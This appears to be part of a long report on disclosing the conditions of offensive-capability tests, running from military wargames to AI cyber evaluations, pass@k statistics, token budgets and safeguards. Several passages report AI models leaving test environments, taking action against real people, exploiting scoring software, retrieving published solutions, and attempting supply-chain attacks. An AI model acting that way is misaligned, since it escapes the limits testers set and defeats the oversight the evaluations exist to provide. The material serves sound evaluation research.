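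An outside review shows how much the command's account left out. The Defense Science Board (2003), which advises the US secretary of defense, heard short presentations on the results. Its members were impressed by the joint headquarters and the shared network, which did not depend much on the enemy being free to act, but were less persuaded by effects-based operations and net assessment. They complained that the command had not separated what happened from its interpretation of it. They also could not tell how far the organisers had let Red try to keep US forces out of the region, although attacks of this kind were among those the organisers had restricted most.

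The board suggested a better order for the account: what happened, what each side attempted, what the command thought it had learned, and what it planned to do next. It would be hard to follow that order without mentioning that the fleet had been refloated.

### Twenty-two years to publication

Before the exercise, officials said their report to Congress would be ready that autumn, according to DVIDS's *Largest Military Experiment to Test Transformation Theories*. The 752-page final report did not become public until 2012. Jones requested Van Riper's memo in 2013, and the Pentagon released it with redactions in 2024, after five agencies had reviewed it (National Security Archive, 2024). Van Riper told Jones that officials could have released the same redacted version the day after he wrote the memo.

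Secrecy also hurt the command. A commenter on Fabius Maximus who described working at the command wrote that its restrictions on the findings left journalists to rely on Van Riper and the reporter who broke the story. Another commenter accused Van Riper of inventing missile boats that his force had not been assigned, but offered no evidence. According to the memo, Red had to justify every capability in detail before the exercise began. Published rules and a list of each side's forces would have let readers check the accusation quickly.

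### Rules of engagement

Security testers already write down their rules before a test starts. NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (SP 800-115, 2008) calls these detailed guidelines and limits "rules of engagement". They authorise the testers to carry out the listed activities without asking again. Breaking into a network without permission is usually a crime, so the rules protect the testers as well as the target. NIST's template covers the systems to attack, permitted and forbidden techniques, the timetable, emergency contacts, data handling, and the conditions for halting the test. The people responsible sign the document.

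An AI model does not sign the rules, so the testers also have to disclose whether they put each rule in the model's instructions, enforced it with a technical barrier, or only wrote it in their own plan. If a model attacks a forbidden server, readers need to know whether it ignored an instruction or was never told about the limit, in which case the attack shows only that the testers left the server within reach.

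Permitted targets and methods are the easiest rules to publish. The others need more care, because testers can change them almost without noticing.

A **hint** is any help towards the solution that the stated starting conditions do not include. In Millennium Challenge, Blue's commander praised a planned special-forces operation as a sign that net assessment worked, but according to Van Riper the key information had come straight from the control group. The organisers later constructed a link to the net-assessment database. Similarly, if a tester in an AI test mentions which service is vulnerable, the model may get credit for discovering it.

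Human help with a single step can greatly change the result of a long attack. Suppose an attack has five steps and a model has an independent 80 percent chance of succeeding at each. It will complete all five in about 33 percent of runs (0.8⁵). If a person may fix one failed step in each run, the figure rises to about 74 percent. Both figures are useful, but only the first measures the model working alone.

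**Restarts.** A model that succeeds in 30 percent of its runs will appear to succeed in 51 percent (1 − 0.7²) if the testers restart every failed run once and count only the better result. Restarting after a server crash is reasonable, so the report should give the reason for each restart, along with the total number and whether the model kept any information from the earlier attempt.

**Stopping conditions.** Testers need a limit on time or spending, and a rule for halting a run that endangers other systems. They may miss slow successes if they stop runs that look hopeless, and they inflate the success rate if they extend runs that look promising.

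**Excluded runs.** AISI disclosed the interrupted run it left out of its Zero Energy results. Readers also need to know whether the person who excluded a run had seen how it was going, since it is easier to find a fault in a run that failed.

Testers sometimes have good reason to change the rules after seeing results, for example when an early run shows that a target is broken. They should number the versions of the rules and report the results for each version separately. A pooled figure of 10 successes in 20 runs could hide 1 in 10 under the original rules and 9 in 10 under easier ones.

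A short log can record each change: the old rule, the new rule, the time, the reason, who decided, what results that person had seen, and which runs the change affected. Kernan said he would have preferred to test many of the concepts in simulation, where he could stop, turn back the clock and try again. AI testers can usually do this by resetting the cyber range, and they have no troops waiting, so they can fix a problem and still finish the runs under the original rules.

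### Whether fixed rules tame the attacker

Rules of engagement limit where an attacker may go and what harm it may do, but they need not specify a route. Van Riper had to get his weapons approved in advance and accept a ban on major night attacks, and he still surprised Blue with couriers, signal lights and a first strike. His most serious complaints were about officials overruling his decisions after play began. Fixed rules can protect an inventive attacker by preventing organisers from banning a tactic just because it worked.

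The objection is that real attackers have no rules of engagement. They can bribe an employee, break into a supplier or wait for a holiday weekend. Organisers base the rules on the attacks they can imagine and the systems they are willing to risk, so they may exclude the attack that would have taught them most. In Millennium Challenge, Red planned to stop US forces from reaching the region, but the organisers had ruled out much of that plan before play began. That restriction would have weakened the test even if they had announced it in advance and never changed it.

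The objection is right that a network that survives a restricted attacker may still fall to an unrestricted one, and publishing the restriction does not change that. But testers can lose less coverage by forbidding harmful effects, such as damage to outside systems, and leaving the choice of technique open. When they have to refuse a move, they can record that the attacker wanted to make it, so that the defender knows what to test next. Van Riper did this for the terrorist attacks that the organisers refused, including one on a tanker aircraft.

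### Runs that break the rules

AI systems sometimes go outside the limits of a test. In July 2026, OpenAI models left their test environment during a cyber evaluation. Testers therefore need to decide in advance how to score such a run, because afterwards they will know which choice makes the result look better.

Suppose a model makes 20 attempts to reach a goal. It succeeds within the rules in eight, succeeds by breaking a rule in four, and fails in eight. The testers could truthfully publish any of three success rates.

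| Treatment of the four rule-breaking runs | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Count them as successes | 12 of 20, or 60 percent |
| Leave them out | 8 of 16, or 50 percent |
| Count them as failures | 8 of 20, or 40 percent |

The right choice depends on the purpose of the test. If the test measures whether the model can complete the intended attack, a run in which it found the answer in the scoring software should not count as a success, though it may still be evidence of a different and perhaps more worrying hacking skill. If the test measures whether the model stays within its instructions, all four runs are failures, provided that the instructions contained the rule. Leaving the runs out is the hardest choice to defend, because they are the ones a reader would most want to know about.

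The report should therefore give all three counts, state which rule each of the four runs broke, and explain how the headline figure accounts for them. It should also list separately the runs that the testers halted as soon as they broke a rule, because nobody knows whether those runs would have succeeded within the rules.

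## Disclose attempts, computing, money and people

Even when nobody changes the rules, one side can have far more attempts, computing, money or people than the other. Readers who don't know how much each side had may credit skill or technology for a result that came largely from this difference.

### Six fighters against eighteen

In February 2004, US Air Force F-15C fighters reportedly lost more than 90 percent of their mock battles against the Indian Air Force during the Cope India exercise at Gwalior. *Indian Air Force Defeats U.S. Fighters in Exercise*, a brief from the Lexington Institute, a US think tank, attributes the figure to Randy Cunningham, a member of Congress.

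The Americans brought six F-15Cs. The Aviationist's *Cope India* (2014) puts the Indian force at up to eighteen aircraft in a typical battle, while AIN, an aviation news outlet, reports that the Americans were outnumbered by more than three to one. The F-15s also flew without the radar plane that normally supports them, and India sent its most experienced pilots against an ordinary US squadron.

Accounts differ on the missiles. According to The Aviationist, India asked the Americans not to use their AMRAAM missile, so they could not simulate any shots from beyond visual range. AIN reports that they could simulate shots with it, but only out to 20 miles instead of more than 60, and without the missile's own radar. The Indian pilots could simulate missiles that guided themselves. Either limit on the Americans would have made it harder for the F-15s to shoot before the enemy got close, as they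 usually do.

Force size alone could explain much of the result. In Lanchester's square law, a simple model of combat, eighteen aircraft that fight six identical ones to the end destroy all six and lose only about one (√(18² − 6²) ≈ 17 survive). Real air combat is more complicated, but a loss rate means little without the size of each force.

The Lexington Institute used the Cope India result to argue that it was "time to get serious about modernizing U.S. fighters". Its brief mentioned the three-to-one odds but not the missile limits. AIN describes a stronger reading, that the US Air Force would be helpless against the latest Russian aircraft unless it replaced its older fighters one for one with F-22s and F-35s. The exercise did not compare the aircraft on equal terms, though the Air Force may have needed new fighters for other reasons. The US commander, Colonel Mike Snodgrass, drew a safer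 lesson, that the Indians' tactics were more advanced than his side had expected.

### One attempt or sixteen

In an AI test, the simplest way to outnumber a target is to attack it repeatedly. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. Therefore:

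pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A system that succeeds 30 percent of the time scores 30 percent at k = 1, about 94 percent at k = 8 and over 99 percent at k = 16. The right k depends on the purpose of the test. A high k is appropriate when an attacker can retry cheaply without anyone noticing, and k = 1 is appropriate when the target locks the attacker out after the first alarm.

Published cyber results use different values. The research group Epoch AI lists several in the appendix to *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The last column of the table shows the score each method would give the same imaginary system with a 30 percent chance of success on every task.

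| Test | Measure | Score if p = 30% |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's capture-the-flag tasks | pass@1 | 30% |
| Anthropic's SCONE-Bench, on flaws in blockchain contracts | pass@8 | 94% |
| OpenAI's capture-the-flag tasks | pass@12 | 98.6% |
| OpenAI's cyber ranges | pass@16 | 99.7% |

A pass@k score can be unclear even when k is stated. OpenAI runs each capture-the-flag task 16 times and reports pass@12 "over the best set of rollouts" (a rollout is one attempt). If a model succeeds once in 16 attempts, a random set of 12 includes the success 75 percent of the time, but the most favourable set always includes it. Publishing the number of successes for each task would show which calculation OpenAI used.

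The formula fails when attempts are not independent or when p varies. Suppose a model always solves 30 of 100 tasks and never solves the other 70. Its average pass@1 and pass@16 are both 30 percent, but the formula gives 99.7 percent for pass@16. Testers should therefore calculate pass@k for each task and then average the results. Putting the average p into the formula instead will usually overstate pass@k.

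Attempts at a single task can also affect one another. A model that keeps notes from earlier attempts should improve. A fault in the range can make every attempt fail for the same reason. On a defended network, the first failed attempt may alert staff, who then block the rest.

### What ten runs can show

Tests on cyber ranges are slow and expensive, so testers often run a model only about ten times. A confidence interval shows how uncertain the resulting success rate is. If the test were repeated many times, about 95 percent of the 95 percent intervals would contain the true rate.

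The Wilson interval works well for small samples. Let n be the number of runs, p̂ the observed success rate, and z = 1.96 for a 95 percent interval. The interval extends equally on both sides of a centre:

- centre = (p̂ + z²/(2n)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)
- half-width = (z ÷ (1 + z²/n)) × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))

For three successes in ten runs, the centre is 0.356 and the half-width is 0.248, so the interval runs from about 11 to 60 percent. Thirty successes in 100 runs would narrow it to between 22 and 40 percent.

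These intervals matter when people compare models. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved a range called The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, and an earlier version solved it in 3 of 10. The Wilson interval for 6 in 10 is 31 to 83 percent, which overlaps heavily with the interval for 3 in 10. If the two versions were equally good and had nine successes between them in twenty attempts, the newer one would get at least six of those successes by chance about 18 percent of the time. The scores on The Last Ones are therefore weak evidence by themselves that the newer version is better, though it probably is, since it also solved a second range that the earlier version had failed to solve.

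A score of zero needs the most care. The simplest textbook interval, p̂ ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), shrinks to nothing when p̂ = 0, as if ten failures had proved that success was impossible. To find how high the true rate could plausibly be, testers can solve (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 0.26. A model that succeeds 26 percent of the time will still fail ten times in a row about 5 percent of the time. No success in ten attempts therefore allows a true rate of up to about 26 percent, using a one-sided 95 percent bound. (The upper end of the two-sided Wilson interval is slightly higher, at 28 percent.)

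Testers can often narrow the range by reporting partial progress. A model that fails ten times at the last step of an attack is much closer to success than one that fails ten times at the first.

When a test covers many tasks, the choice of tasks adds further uncertainty, because repeating the same tasks does not show how a model would do on others. AISI accounts for this by resampling both tasks and runs when it estimates the length of the tasks models can complete.

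### Larger budgets, better results

The token budget can change a result as much as the number of attempts. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, at different token budgets on two cyber ranges. One range simulated a 32-step attack on a corporate network, and the other simulated a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

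Performance rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling brought a similar gain. AISI saw no levelling off. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens brought gains of up to 59 percent and required no particular technical skill from the person running the model.

Newer models also did better with the same token budget. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o, the oldest model, completed an average of 1.7 steps on the corporate network, while Claude Opus 4.6, the newest, completed 9.8. On the industrial range, the most recent models averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 of the seven steps.

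The best single run completed 22 of the 32 corporate steps, or 69 percent. AISI estimated that those steps would take a human expert about six of the 14 hours needed for the whole attack, or 43 percent, so the number of steps completed is a poor measure of effort. The estimate of human time is also uncertain, since AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* gives 20 hours for the 32-step range.

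AISI and the security firm Irregular found a similar pattern on separate tasks. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the models solved about 8 percent of the institute's tasks only after it raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A tester who stopped at 10 million would have recorded that the models could not solve those tasks. Runs with the higher limit cost only about $10 on average. Most of the cost of a good estimate comes from running many tasks many times.

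An attacker can use the same number of tokens for a few long attempts or many short ones. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens and 30 percent with 50 million. One long attempt uses as many tokens as 25 short ones, and if those were independent, at least one would succeed 72 percent of the time (1 − 0.95²⁵). But some attacks take more than 2 million tokens, so short attempts can never complete them. A report should therefore give the token budget for each attempt as well as the total.

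### Comparing systems on equal terms

Testers who compare two systems have to decide which resource to equalise. Models given the same token budget may cost different amounts, because developers charge different prices per token, and models given the same spending limit may take different amounts of time. Readers need to know which resource the testers equalised, because that choice determines what the comparison measures.

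A small budget can hide part of a new model's advantage, even when every model gets the same budget. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task when it tracks progress over time, partly because the best models would otherwise solve almost everything. It acknowledges that this limit understates what models can do, and that recent models benefit most from higher limits. Testers can avoid the problem by running each model at several budgets and publishing all the results.

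Irregular suggests comparing cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. If ten attempts cost $10 each and three succeed, the cost per success is about $33, although someone could truthfully report that a successful attack cost $10. Cost per success also depends on the token budget. It is high when the budget is too small, because the model rarely succeeds, and when the budget is too large, because the testers keep paying for runs that went wrong much earlier. The lowest cost per success across budgets is a reasonable estimate of what the attack would cost a competent attacker.

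Reports should also include money spent beyond the successful run. In one AISI experiment, a model found a five-step route to other users' data for under £150 in tokens, while the whole project, which tried several models, used less than £1,000. Both figures are worth publishing because the first covers only the successful attack and the second includes the search for it.

### The dispute over Mythos and software flaws

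In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) called the model "strikingly capable at computer security tasks". Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations access so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software. After a month, the company reported that its partners had found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities, and that several were finding bugs over ten times faster than before.

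Published vulnerabilities also rose sharply. Epoch AI counted the high-severity and critical vulnerabilities published by 21 notable organisations. The number was 142 percent above its 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent above it in May.

Spending rose at the same time. Glasswing offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and OpenAI had a similar programme called Daybreak. Organisations that search much harder will find more flaws even with an old model. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was clearly better than earlier models at exploiting known flaws, but that nobody could tell how much better it was at finding new ones on a fixed budget.

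The security technologist Bruce Schneier went further in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, calling it "just not true" that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities and criticising Anthropic for withholding details. His criticism of the secrecy is fair, but without those details it is hard to show either that Mythos is better or that the models are equal, so Epoch AI's more cautious conclusion has better support.

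Reports from individual companies have the same gap. The security company Palo Alto Networks found 75 bugs with Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, compared with its usual five to ten a month, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention*. To interpret the increase, readers would need to know how many hours and how much money the company spent looking for bugs before and after it started using the models. A better test would give an old and a new model the same code, harness and budget, and have reviewers judge the findings without knowing which model produced them.

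### What happened at curl

The case of curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet, shows how hard such comparisons are without a controlled test. According to *curl up 2026 summary* (daniel.haxx.se, 2026), on the blog of curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, other AI tools had prompted 200 to 300 bug fixes in the eight to ten months before Mythos scanned the code. The Mythos scan in May listed five vulnerabilities as confirmed. The curl team accepted one, of low severity. Stenberg counted three of the others as false positives and one as an ordinary bug, while Epoch AI counted all four as false positives.

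Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was "primarily marketing", but he acknowledged that earlier tools had found the easier bugs first, which left Mythos with a harder search. One scan of heavily checked code can't show how Mythos would have compared with those tools if each had started from the same version. Stenberg did not run the scan himself, and his account gives no token budget or cost for it.

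The number of reports was already rising before that scan. In April, Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (daniel.haxx.se, 2026) that they were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. According to AISLE (2026), a security company that sells a competing tool, his May post then prompted more people to search for flaws, and curl disclosed a record 18 vulnerabilities with its next release. Part of the increase in known flaws therefore probably came from extra attention, not from any one model.

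In August, Stenberg wrote that Mythos and OpenAI's Codex Security were finding nothing more. *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026) reports that AISLE's system then found six vulnerabilities within days. Fort works for AISLE, which has an obvious interest in the comparison, but the case clearly shows that a search can find nothing in code that still has flaws.

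Anthropic's OSS Scanner sent curl another 45 claimed vulnerabilities in November. The scanner uses Mythos and other Claude models (Gooding, 2026, *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings*). Stenberg (2026) wrote in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that he did not think Anthropic had said exactly which model it used or how often it repeated the scans. The curl team confirmed five vulnerabilities, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and rejected the other four. Without the number of scans, nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether the longer list came from a better system or from more searching.

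The people who check the findings are also a resource. In his October slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) estimated that assessing a report takes hours to days. Even at four hours each, 45 reports would take 180 hours, or more than a month of full-time work. Anyone who claims that AI found flaws cheaply should state who checked the findings and whether the reported cost includes that work.

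### AI agents against professionals

Comparisons with people raise all these problems at once. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had ten professionals and several AI agents look for vulnerabilities in a university's live network of about 8,000 machines. They built one of the agents, ARTEMIS, a harness in which a supervising model assigns tasks to sub-agents. The better of its two versions found nine valid vulnerabilities and came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals.

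The researchers paid each professional a flat $2,000 and asked for at least ten hours of work. They ran ARTEMIS for 16 hours but scored only the first ten, to match the time people had. Each professional worked alone, while ARTEMIS had up to eight sub-agents active at once and an average of about three. Running sub-agents in parallel is a real advantage of the system, and a buyer would benefit from it. But a team of people can also divide up a network, and the ten professionals together found 49 different vulnerabilities. The result therefore supports a claim about how ARTEMIS compares with a single professional, but not with a team.

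The abstract gives a cost of $18 an hour for "certain ARTEMIS variants", compared with $60 for a professional. The $18 version came seventh out of 15. The version that came second cost $59 an hour, so it would be wrong to attribute the second-place result to a system costing $18 an hour.

The price of human testing also depends on how it is calculated. Sixty dollars an hour matches the average US salary for the job, but a participant who worked exactly ten hours earned $200 an hour. The ARTEMIS price covers only fees for using the models and excludes the time of the research team member who watched the agents throughout.

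Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they had too few participants for reliable statistical tests. The top-ranked professional had also done a lot of work before the official start. The ranking is good evidence that an AI agent could compete with professionals in late 2025, but not that it would beat nine in ten of them.

A more recent comparison depends even more on an assumed wage. *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* (2026) reports $109 in model fees for a set of hacking tasks, against $17,218 for equivalent human work, a 156-fold saving. The human figure assumes €45 ($48.54) an hour, which implies about 355 hours. At $200 an hour, the saving would be roughly 650-fold. Publishing the hours lets readers apply their own wage.

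*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) used a more controlled design to compare four AI agents with human teams. The agents and the people received the same information about each challenge, and the researchers limited the model fees for each challenge. Readers of such a comparison also need to know how many people were on each human team and how many hours the team worked.

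### What to disclose

A report on an offensive-capability exercise should include the following details about resources, for every system or group in a comparison:

- **Attempts:** how many attempts each system made at each task, how many succeeded, and which ones the score includes. If the score is pass@k, the report should give k and the method of calculation.
- **Uncertainty:** a confidence interval and the method used to calculate it, especially when there were few runs or no successes.
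- **Limits:** the maximum tokens, turns, time and money for each attempt, and how many attempts ended because they reached a limit. If many did, a larger budget might well have changed the result.
- **Computing:** the exact model version, the tokens each attempt used, and the number of agents working at once.
- **Money:** the total cost, including failed attempts, and the cost per success. Prices change, so the report should give token counts and the date of the prices too.
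- **People:** how many people took part, their experience, hours and pay, and whether they worked alone or in teams. This includes anyone who guided the AI system, watched it or checked its findings.
- **Matching:** which resources the testers made equal, and which side the remaining differences favoured.

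## Disclose what each side was given

Two sides can have the same numbers, time and money but very different equipment and information. A leaked report on the F-35 fighter started an argument about this in 2015, and both camps had most of their facts right.

### Seventeen dogfights

In January 2015 an F-35A flew 17 mock dogfights against an F-16 at Edwards, a US flight-test centre. The F-35's pilot wrote in an internal report that the plane "remained at a distinct energy disadvantage for every engagement", meaning it had less speed and power to spare for turning. The blog War is Boring obtained the report and argued that the F-35 could not beat an F-16 in a close, turning fight. Military.com also obtained the report and quotes it in *Pentagon Defends F-35 After Report Says it Can't Dogfight*.

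The Pentagon's F-35 office replied that the article "does not tell the entire story". The aircraft was an early test model without the software for the F-35's sensors, the coating that hides the aircraft from radar, or the equipment that lets a pilot aim a missile by looking at the target. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-35 SPO Responds to “Can’t Dogfight” Blog*, the office's spokesman said the flights had the narrower purpose of showing that the F-35 could manoeuvre to the edge of its limits without exceeding them. He added that the F-35 was designed to destroy enemies from long range.

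*Leaked F-35 Report Confirms Serious Air Combat Deficiencies*, by two analysts at the US watchdog group POGO, gives the critics' answer that long-range sensors do not help an aircraft turn, and that a coating that hides it from radar does not hide it from a pilot's eyes. The F-16 also had handicaps, as it was a two-seat model from the 1980s carrying two external fuel tanks, while the F-35 carried nothing on its wings or in its weapon bays. Military.com noted that nothing in the office's reply seemed to contradict the finding about manoeuvring.

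The missing aiming equipment is a better objection to the test result than the missing coating. According to POGO, the F-35 had to use a manoeuvre to point its nose fast enough for a missile shot, which used up its energy and left it exposed if the shot failed. A pilot who could aim by looking would not have had to point the nose. The complete aircraft might therefore win dogfights that the test aircraft lost, even if it turned no better. The control software also limited hard defensive turns to 6.5 g, below the 9 g in the specification. A later version could raise that limit but not enlarge the wings.

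So the result and the office's list of conditions can both be true. The flights showed that an F-35 in that state manoeuvred worse than a burdened F-16, but not which aircraft would win a fight that began at long range. The office said that groups of four F-35s had beaten groups of four F-16s every time, but readers would need the same details about those encounters, including the missiles and the starting distances, before giving the claim much weight.

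### Two models called Mythos Preview

The F-35 office could at least identify the aircraft by its number, AF-2. But in spring 2026, many people compared AI models without knowing that two versions of one model had the same name.

An early checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview, which is a copy of the model that Anthropic saved during training, scored 3 in 10 on AISI's range The Last Ones. A stronger version scored 6 in 10. After OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the range in 2 of 10 attempts, Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 was nearly level with Mythos. But Anthropic had given its Glasswing partners the stronger version, and AISI published the results for that version only later.

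Epoch AI labels the two versions of Mythos "Early" and "April" and found the early one very close to GPT-5.5 in cyber ability. On its index, which combines about fifteen tests, the April version was seven months ahead of the trend (90 percent confidence interval: 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 was three months ahead (1 to 5 months). People who said that GPT-5.5 had caught up with Mythos were often right about the version they had results for, but it was a mistake to apply that conclusion to the version Anthropic's partners were using.

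GPT-5.5's score on The Last Ones rose from 2 in 10 runs to 3 in 10 between AISI's reports, and AISI didn't explain the change in the later post. A difference of one run could easily be due to chance, but readers can't tell whether AISI ran the test again, changed a setting or received a different checkpoint. Testers can prevent such doubts by reporting the model's exact identifier, the date they received the model, and whether customers get the same version.

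### What the small models saw

*AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* (Fort, April 2026) describes tests of whether cheaper models could find the flaws that Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos Preview. Eight small or cheap models, most with freely downloadable weights, all found a serious flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. One of them cost 11 cents per million tokens.

Fort gave each model only the flawed function and an explanation of what it did and which of its inputs came from the network. The models had no tools and answered in a single reply. For a subtler flaw in another operating system, OpenBSD, the prompt included a hint to consider "wraparound", the arithmetic error the flaw depends on. Even with this hint, only one of the eight models found the whole flaw, and another found part of it.

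Mythos had to search whole codebases, which contain a great many functions that might be flawed. But unlike the small models, it had a harness that let it run the code, test its guesses and confirm crashes. The difference in how much code the models had to search is probably more important than the difference in tools. Fort acknowledged that the small models' scores were an upper limit on what they would achieve in a fully autonomous search.

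The small models also did not build working attacks. Fort told them which protections FreeBSD lacked and asked how they would exploit the flaw. Several gave plausible plans, which Fort did not test. Mythos had produced a working exploit that split its payload across 15 network requests. None of the small models proposed that method when Fort described the space limit that made it necessary.

After publication, a reader on X pointed out that one of the models still reported a flaw in the repaired version of the FreeBSD function. Fort then ran six models three times each on both versions. They reported a flaw in all 18 runs on the original code, but also in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired code. A model that always answered "vulnerable" would also have scored 18 out of 18 on the original. If one function in a thousand were flawed, and models raised false alarms at the same rate on the rest,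 a full scan would produce about 666 false alarms for one real flaw (999 × 12/18). The rate on ordinary code is probably lower, because a repaired function looks much like a flawed one, but detecting the flaw in the original function is still weak evidence that a model could usefully search a whole program.

People who repeated the result often left out these conditions. In *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?*, Newport wrote that all eight models had "discovered the same issue", but didn't mention that they had seen only one function. He also listed a post by the chief executive of the AI company Hugging Face as a separate finding, but a commenter pointed out that it described the same experiment. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* did explain that Fort had given the models snippets of code, but anyone who read only the headline would have missed this.

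Fort's tests support the claim that cheap models can recognise some serious flaws once someone or something has found the right piece of code. Fort also argues that a good harness can find that code, and that the system around a model therefore matters more than the model. The tests did not include finding the code, and Fort's company sells such a system. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* offers some outside support for the argument, describing how Niels Provos replicated findings like those of Mythos by running older Claude models in a harness.

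### Tools, the internet and a place to start

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, says in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that developers' results are hard to compare because they build their own harnesses and give their models different tools. A report should therefore name the harness, list the tools, and state whether the model could start other agents to help it.

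The report should state separately whether internet access was available. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.6 on a commercial practice network with 27 hidden flags. The model captured 14 flags both when it worked alone and when it could start additional agents. The count rose to 19 when those agents could also communicate as a team. The increase was not good evidence for teamwork, because the researchers found that the agents had retrieved published solutions and could verify only 14 of the 19 flags as legitimate.

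Internet access also makes a test more realistic, because real attackers have it. AISI allowed it in some tests for that reason, but tightened its controls after agents took action against real people during a cyber evaluation (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). Scores from before and after such a change may not be comparable, even for the same model on the same range.

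Testers also choose how much the attacker knows about the target. Several benchmarks in Epoch AI's list give the model a description of the flaw it has to exploit. OpenAI runs another, CVE-Bench, without the description or the source code, so the model has to find the flaw first. A high score with a description provided is evidence that a model could exploit published flaws, but much weaker evidence that it could discover new ones.

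The starting position in the network can matter just as much. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, explains how the configuration error in Zero Energy changed the models' starting position. A router let them disguise their connections as coming from inside the network, so they could reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines.

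Testers can measure the value of a better start by testing a model with and without it. The index in Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier AI as the Attacker* scores a model's progress through an attack with login credentials and again without them. It also separates finding flaws that testers planted in a small section of code from finding new ones in a large section. If a model did well only with credentials, a company would learn that protecting its passwords was worth the effort.

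### Safeguards on and off

Safeguards probably cause more confusion than any other access condition, because people use one result to judge both what a model can do and how much of that ability a customer can get. The Frontier Model Forum reports that developers often test a model before adding safeguards, again afterwards to see how much the safeguards help, and once more close to release, because late training can change the model.

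When a released model fails a test, the result alone can't show whether its safeguards caused the failure. If they did, a criminal who bypasses them can use the model's full capability.

A test without safeguards has the opposite weakness, because it doesn't show what an ordinary user could do. GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successes on Zero Energy are evidence of what it could do for someone with an unrestricted copy, such as a thief or a customer whom the developer had exempted from the filters. If a model succeeded in 12 of 12 attempts without safeguards and its released version succeeded in 1 of 100, the two results together would indicate a dangerous model with useful but imperfect protection. Readers would overestimate the immediate danger from customers if they saw only the 12 of 12, and might conclude that the model was bad at hacking if they saw only the 1 of 100.

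"Safeguards off" is also imprecise, because a model's training may still lead it to refuse requests when its filters are removed. AISI ran Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol without their providers' filters in its July 2026 tests, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Testers should say which safeguards they removed and how many runs ended in a refusal.

A report on a test of the released product should give the date and describe how hard the testers tried to get round the safeguards. A plain request for help with an attack is a much weaker test than a week of work by someone skilled at evading filters. The date matters because someone may find a new way round the safeguards the day after the test ends. Outside testers who have access to only one version of a model can still publish a useful result if they state which of the two questions it leaves open.

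### The target's protections

A report should describe the defender's equipment in as much detail as the attacker's. Modern software has built-in protections, called mitigations, that make flaws harder to exploit. One common mitigation shuffles the positions of code in memory so that an attacker can't predict them.

Epoch AI notes that two benchmarks with similar names use opposite settings for standard mitigations. ExploitBench contains 41 flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, and leaves the mitigations on. ExploitGym contains 898 flaws in V8, the Linux kernel and other programs, and turns the mitigations off. A result of 50 percent would therefore mean something different on each, even if they scored success the same way. Turning mitigations off is reasonable for testing whether a model can turn a flaw into an attack at all, but misleading for testing whether the attack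 would work on an ordinary computer.

Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that GPT-6 Astra has since scored 100 percent on ExploitBench. That score does not mean the model can take over a computer through its browser, because the benchmark's attacks end inside the browser's sandbox, a barrier between web pages and the rest of the machine. When GPT-6 Astra found a new flaw in a common browser, Irregular disclosed that the test ran with the sandbox for web content disabled. A real attacker would have needed a second flaw to escape the sandbox.

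Newport repeats a complaint that Mythos's attack on Firefox worked only with common security features disabled. That is a good reason not to say that Mythos could break into anyone's Firefox. But as with the F-35, the result still matters despite the condition. Exploiting the browser's engine is a difficult step in a real attack, and a model that can do it needs fewer additional skills to carry one out.

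If a protection was missing from a test, the report should say whether the testers turned it off or the product never had it. In the FreeBSD case, the operating system did not randomize its kernel's memory layout, so an attacker would have found the same weakness on real machines.

Zero Energy encrypted or signed its internal traffic, kept a separate workstation for administrators and ran software that automatically looks for attacks on individual machines. But Zorz reports that AISI turned off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that isolates login secrets, because it did not work well on the range's simulated machines. Attackers often move through Windows networks by stealing such secrets, so this may have made the task easier, though we can't tell from the test by how much. The machines also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.

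### Ranges that fight back

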